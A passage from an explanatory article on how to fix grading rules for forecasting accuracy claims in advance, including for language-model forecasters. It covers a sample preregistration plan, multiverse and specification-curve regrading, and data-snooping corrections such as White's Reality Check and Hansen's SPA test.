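The World Cup benchmark shows why the plan needs rules for failures. Data collection from an eighth model, Claude Fable 5, stopped for a time because of what Schröder and colleagues describe as US sanctions. The model had 668 errors in 1,248 attempts, and they left it out of the main comparison. Mistral Large needed a second request 114 times to produce a usable answer. Deciding how to treat such cases after seeing the scores can favor or hurt a particular model.

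It also shows why the plan should name one main score. Each of the seven models forecast every match under 12 combinations of timing, web access and prompt, which gives 84 scores. Schröder and colleagues chose the forecasts from 24 hours before kickoff as their main ones. In one of the other combinations, with forecasts from two hours before kickoff, the best model scored 0.497 and the bookmakers 0.498 (lower is better). With 84 scores to choose from, a lead of 0.001 over the bookmakers is weak evidence of skill.

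The plan for the pilot could fit on one page:

| Item | Commitment |
|---|---|
| Question | Will the US unemployment rate for the next month be higher than the rate for the latest month? Both are the seasonally adjusted figures, to one decimal place, that the Bureau of Labor Statistics first publishes for each month. No change counts as "no". |
| Period | The evaluator asks the question after each of 24 monthly releases, starting with the figure for January 2027. |
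| Model | The system uses one exact model version, which the plan names. The software checks the version at every run and stops if it differs. If the developer withdraws the model, the test ends early. Any replacement gets a separate table. |
| Prompt | The plan includes the full prompt, the search tools and all settings. The developer may tune them only on months before January 2027. The forecast is the median of five runs. |
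| Deadline | The system forecasts within 24 hours of each release. |
| Missing forecasts | If a run fails or gives an unusable answer, the software repeats it once. The median uses the runs that succeed. If fewer than three succeed, the evaluator enters 50%. |
| Primary metric | The evaluator subtracts the system's average Brier score from that of a reference forecast. The reference is the share of months from 2015 to 2024 in which the first published rate rose. The evaluator calculates it now and writes the number here. |
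| Secondary metrics | The evaluator also reports the log score, with forecasts capped at 1% and 99%, and accuracy with a threshold of 50%. Neither can replace the primary metric. |
| Exclusions | The evaluator drops a question only if the bureau publishes no figure for that month within 90 days of the scheduled date. The question then counts for neither the system nor the reference. If the latest month has no figure, the evaluator asks no question. |
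| Conclusion | The evaluator reports the difference with a 95% interval and makes no claim that the system is better or worse than the reference. |
| Records | The evaluator publishes this plan on a registry before the first forecast, without a waiting period. A timestamping service signs the hash of every forecast on the day the system makes it. |
| Amendments | The evaluator publishes each change as a new dated version, with the reason and the number of outcomes and scores already known. The old version stays online. A change applies only to later questions, and the final report gives the primary result with and without it. |

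Suppose the 11th question resolves when the bureau publishes a rate of 4.5%, up from 4.4%. Two days later, the bureau corrects the figure to 4.4% because of a processing error. Under the plan, the first figure counts, so the answer stays "yes" even though the rate didn't rise. The evaluator may reasonably want corrections to count in future, so they publish a second version of the plan, under which any correction within seven days replaces the first figure. They also note in it that 11 outcomes were already known when they made the change. By then the system has already answered the 12th question, so the new rule applies from the 13th. In the final report, the evaluator gives the primary result under the original rule for all 24 questions, then again with the new rule applied from the 13th question, and states that the correction to the 11th question's figure prompted the change.

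## Checking an accuracy claim whose rule was not fixed in advance

Many accuracy claims have no dated grading plan, or none that outsiders can see. Readers can still look for signs that the grading rule was chosen after the outcomes were known, regrade the forecasts under other reasonable rules, adjust the best result for the number of alternatives tried, and ask for a new test on questions whose outcomes aren't yet known. Regrading requires the individual forecasts, so if a developer publishes only a headline number, readers can do little more than look for signs of a late choice.

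### Listing the choices

Suppose a company reports that its system was right 59% of the time about whether unemployment would rise over three months. For each of the six parts of the grading rule, a reader can list the alternatives the company could have chosen. It could have used one month or six, required a rise of at least 0.1 percentage points, or reported the Brier score instead of accuracy.

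With language models, the evaluator also chooses how to turn the model's output into an answer. *Predictions from language models for multiple-choice tasks are not robust* (Tsvilodub, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compared five methods on questions about irony, metaphor and other indirect language. For one older OpenAI model, the top-ranked method depended on the type of question, and three of the five ranked first at least once.

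Some features of a published result suggest a late choice, though each can have an innocent explanation:

| Sign | Possible innocent explanation | What to ask for |
|---|---|---|
| An odd cut-off, such as a dead band of ±0.35% | It equals the cost of a trade | Results at nearby values |
| A metric that the team's earlier papers didn't use | The field has adopted a better one | The score under the old metric |
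| Exclusions without a reason | The data were missing | The score with those questions restored |
| A single horizon | Customers need that one | Results at the other horizons |

A paper's wording can also help a reader tell whether the grading rule was chosen after the results were known. Tsvilodub and colleagues had models rate answers on scales such as "likely" and "plausible", and they state that they report the best-performing scale for each model, so each reported score is the best of several.

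Researchers can give a reason for an analysis choice and still have made it after seeing the results. A 2014 paper claimed that hurricanes with feminine names kill more people. The researchers left out the two deadliest storms, Katrina and Audrey, because their statistical model fitted badly with them included. Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson (2015), in *Specification Curve*, point out that the researchers decided this after running the analysis with both storms. A textbook by one of the hurricane researchers suggests 35 ways to handle poor model fit.

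### Regrading under every defensible rule

A multiverse analysis repeats a calculation under every reasonable combination of choices and reports all the results. A specification curve analysis does much the same, but also sorts the results from lowest to highest, marks the choices behind each one, and tests the whole set statistically.

Steegen and colleagues (2016), in *Increasing Transparency Through a Multiverse Analysis*, reanalyzed a study reporting that women's religiosity varied over the menstrual cycle, in opposite directions for single women and women in relationships. To avoid inventing strange alternatives, they took analysis options from the original team's other papers where they could. They found four more ways to divide the cycle into days of high and low fertility in those papers alone. The published result for the first of two samples had a p-value of 0.012, but only seven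 of the 120 reasonable combinations of options gave a p-value below 0.05, about as many as chance would produce.

The same method works for the unemployment claim. Say the system made 200 forecasts that unemployment would rise, giving 60% in half the cases and 40% in the rest, and never specified a horizon or a minimum rise. Two metrics, three horizons and two thresholds give 12 results. For accuracy, the reference forecast always gives the more common answer. For the Brier score, it always gives the base rate. (Both use the test's own outcomes, which favors them slightly.)

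| Horizon | What counts as a rise | Accuracy: system | Accuracy: reference | Brier score: system | Brier score: reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One month | Any increase | 52% | 53% | 0.256 | 0.249 |
| Three months | Any increase | 59% | 50% | 0.242 | 0.250 |
| Six months | Any increase | 54% | 53% | 0.252 | 0.249 |
| One month | At least 0.1 points | 51% | 65% | 0.258 | 0.228 |
| Three months | At least 0.1 points | 56% | 58% | 0.248 | 0.244 |
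| Six months | At least 0.1 points | 53% | 55% | 0.254 | 0.248 |

The system beats the reference in three of the 12 comparisons, and the company published the most favorable one. The system's accuracy is above 50% in every row, so a company that showed only that column could call the result robust. The choice of metric hardly matters, since accuracy and the Brier score give different winners only at six months when any increase counts as a rise. The threshold matters more. At three months, requiring a rise of 0.1 points instead of any increase lowers the system's accuracy by three percentage points and raises the reference's by eight.

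These results don't support a general claim that the system beats a simple forecast, but they leave open whether it has some skill at three months. If a customer sets budgets every quarter and cares about any increase, the second row is the relevant one, and the other rows are weak evidence against its result. Steegen and colleagues note that readers learn nothing from varying a choice when one option is clearly the best. Without an argument that one option is best, they recommend reserving judgment.

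Counting favorable results is not a statistical test, because all 12 come from the same forecasts. Simonsohn and colleagues found 1,728 reasonable ways to analyze the hurricane data. Feminine names went with more deaths in 1,704 of them, but only 37 were statistically significant. To find out what chance would produce, they shuffled the names among the storms 500 times, so that any link between name and deaths was accidental, and repeated all 1,728 analyses each time. At least 37 results were significant in 425 of the 500 shuffles (p = 0.85). The agreement on direction wasn't unusual either (p = 0.16), because similar analyses of the same data tend to point the same way.

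They also analyzed an experiment in which employers received invented résumés with either distinctively Black names or other names. Résumés with Black names got fewer replies in all 90 analyses, and the difference was statistically significant in 85. Shuffled data almost never produced results that strong.

To adapt this test to forecasts, an evaluator can shuffle the system's probabilities among the questions, regrade them under all 12 rules, and count how often the median lead over the reference is at least as large as the actual lead. Forecasts for neighboring months depend on each other, so the evaluator should shuffle them in blocks.

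A critic could manipulate the list of rules by adding a dozen harsh ones, and a developer could do the same with lenient ones. *Crowdsourcing Multiverse Analyses* (2025) proposes having a group of researchers draw up the options. For a forecasting claim, people who haven't seen the scores could draw up the list, starting from the rules of existing benchmarks. They should leave out near-duplicates, which would give one choice extra weight.

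### Correcting for the search

Regrading the forecasts under different rules shows how much the choice of rule affects the result. It takes a separate calculation to tell whether the best result is better than someone would get by luck from trying several rules.

The simplest correction multiplies the p-value by the number of rules tried. Someone guessing by coin toss gets at least 118 of 200 right about 0.7% of the time, so the corrected figure is at most 8% after a search through 12 rules and at most 16% after 24. The correction is too strict when the rules usually agree, as the earlier best-of-K calculation showed for correlated scores.

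White (2000), in *A Reality Check for Data Snooping*, gives a method that allows for the agreement. It was designed for a search through many forecasting models, but it can handle a search through grading rules too:

1. For every question and every rule tried, calculate how far the system beat the reference.
2. Average these leads for each rule and note the largest average.
3. Draw a new set of questions at random from the old one, with repeats allowed, and use the same draw for every rule. If the questions form a time series, draw runs of neighboring ones.
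4. For each rule, subtract the original average lead from the new one, and note the largest difference. The subtraction imitates a world in which the system has no real lead under any rule.
5. Repeat the draw 500 or 1,000 times. The p-value is the share of draws in which the largest difference is at least as big as the original best lead.

White tested the Reality Check on daily forecasts of the S&P 500 share index from June 1991 to May 1994. The candidates were 3,654 simple models, one for each set of three indicators from a list of 29. The best model got the direction right on 54.7% of days, compared with 50.8% for a forecast based on average past returns. Tested as if it were the only model, it had a p-value of 0.0036. The Reality Check raised this to 0.20, so a search this wide would produce such a lead by luck about one time in five. Multiplying the original p-value by 3,654 would have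 given the maximum of 1, because that method doesn't account for how similar the models were.

In 2005, the economist Peter Hansen published a refinement, the test for superior predictive ability (SPA). It divides each average lead by its standard error, which puts accuracy and Brier scores on a common scale and keeps the noisiest rule from dominating. White's step 4 treats every candidate as if it might be exactly as good as the reference, so adding many bad candidates can make a good one harder to detect. The SPA test instead leaves a candidate's deficit in place if it is large (more than about 1.8 standard errors with 200 questions), so that candidate rarely produces the largest difference.

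Sodha applied the SPA test to language models that forecast the next day's returns on Indian shares. The test compared how well each system ranked the shares with how well ridge regression, a simple linear model, ranked them. For sets of 5, 11, 21 and 36 shares, the p-values were 0.63, 0.74, 0.73 and 0.51, so there was no sign that any system outperformed ridge regression.

The results looked very different when measured by squared error. In separate tests on that metric, every version of the language models differed from ridge regression with a p-value below 0.01. The direction is unclear, because Sodha writes in one place that the language models had smaller errors and in another that they seldom beat ridge regression. The SPA test accounted for the number of models tried, but not for the choice between these metrics or the choice of horizon. Sodha's setup also allows horizons of five and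 20 days, but the paper gives results only for one day.

*The Probability of Backtest Overfitting* (Bailey, Borwein and colleagues, 2015) defines that probability as the chance that the option that wins a search on one part of the data ranks below the median on the rest. According to the software documentation for fynance's *pbo*, the procedure divides the test period into blocks, 16 by default, and takes every possible way of splitting them into two halves of eight, which makes 12,870 splits. In each split, it finds the best option in the first half and checks that option's rank in the second. The estimate is the share of splits in which the winner ranks below the median. If the options are equally good, the winner's luck doesn't carry over, and the estimate will be around 50% or higher.

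Bailey and colleagues developed this method for trading strategies, and it can mislead when applied to grading rules. A lenient rule, such as "right at any of three horizons", would give the highest score in both halves of the data, so the estimated probability of overfitting would be near zero even if the system had no skill. Scoring each rule by the system's lead over that rule's reference helps, but a low estimate still shows only that one rule consistently suits the system better than the others, and the system could do worse than the reference under all of them.

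To use White's test, Hansen's test or the overfitting estimate, an evaluator needs the results for every rule they tried, including the ones they abandoned. Recording these takes little work. White shows that someone continuing a search needs only the best lead so far, the largest difference from each random draw, and the settings that reproduce the draws, not the details of earlier attempts. With 500 draws, the record is 501 numbers and a few settings, and a developer could share it without revealing its failed models.

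If there is no record of which grading rules the evaluator tried, a reader can list the ones they might plausibly have tried. In *Data-Snooping, Technical Trading Rule Performance, and the Bootstrap*, Sullivan, Timmermann and White expanded a list of 26 trading rules from an earlier study and applied the Reality Check to the whole set, using 100 years of daily share prices. A reader can do the same with the list of defensible rules for grading a forecasting claim. The corrected p-value will be too low if the evaluator tried more rules than the list contains.

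### Asking for a new live test

A developer may reply that it kept some past data aside and that the system did well on that data too. Bailey and colleagues give several reasons to doubt this evidence. The researcher may have already used the data or may remember what happened in that period, and the result is not adjusted for how many options the researcher tried.

New outcomes avoid these problems. The company can register the winning rule, in this case accuracy at three months with any increase, and have the same version of the system forecast a new set of questions. It no longer matters how the company found the rule. If the reference is right half the time and the system's true accuracy is 59%, an 80% chance of a significant result in a one-sided 5% test takes

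(2.487 × 0.5 ÷ 0.09)² = 191 questions.

But a score chosen because it was the highest of several is probably inflated. If the true accuracy is 55%, the test needs about 620 questions, and the company should plan for a number closer to that. It should also report the new result separately, because pooling it with the old 200 forecasts would include any luck that raised the first score.

### When a late change is right

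Someone could object that this treats every late choice as suspect, even though evaluators sometimes learn from the data that their rule was wrong. The flu contests' planned scoring rule was improper and deserved to be dropped, and no plan could have supplied the missing unemployment rate for October 2025.

The objection is correct about invalid rules. Simonsohn and colleagues want to reduce the influence of arbitrary choices, not justified ones, and they exclude any analysis they consider invalid. An improper score therefore isn't defensible just because somebody planned to use it. But an evaluator with a disappointing result has a motive to find the planned rule invalid. A good reason for changing the rule would hold whichever system benefited, and it would convince someone who hadn't seen the scores, which the evaluator can check by asking such a person.

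As in the unemployment plan, the evaluator should then report both rules, with the reasons and the dates. Suppose a plan named the absolute error, and 70% of the events happened:

| | Planned rule | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Metric (lower is better) | Absolute error | Brier score |
| Date chosen | March 1, before any outcomes | June 10, with 80 of 200 outcomes known |
| Reason | Easy to explain | Absolute error rewards exaggeration |
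| System A, always 70% | 0.42 | 0.21 |
| System B, always 100% | 0.30 | 0.30 |

The change reverses the ranking, and readers can see that the reason for it is sound. The change may still be unfair to System B, whose developer could have exaggerated its probabilities because the planned rule rewarded exaggeration. The Brier score shows that B's probabilities were worse, but not how B would have answered under a proper rule. When awarding a prize, the evaluator should apply the planned rule and use the new one in the next round.

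When a source disappears, the evaluator may be unable to calculate the planned score but can still find the lowest and highest values it could have taken. If 12 of 200 questions lose their source and the system got 110 of the other 188 right, its accuracy on those 188 is 58.5%. Across all 200 questions, counting the 12 as wrong gives 55%, and counting them as right gives 61%. Any replacement source for the 12 would give a score within that range.

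An evaluator who expects a dispute over the grading rule can avoid some of it by planning to use several rules. Simonsohn and colleagues suggest preregistering a whole specification curve, which commits the evaluator to publishing the result under every preregistered rule.
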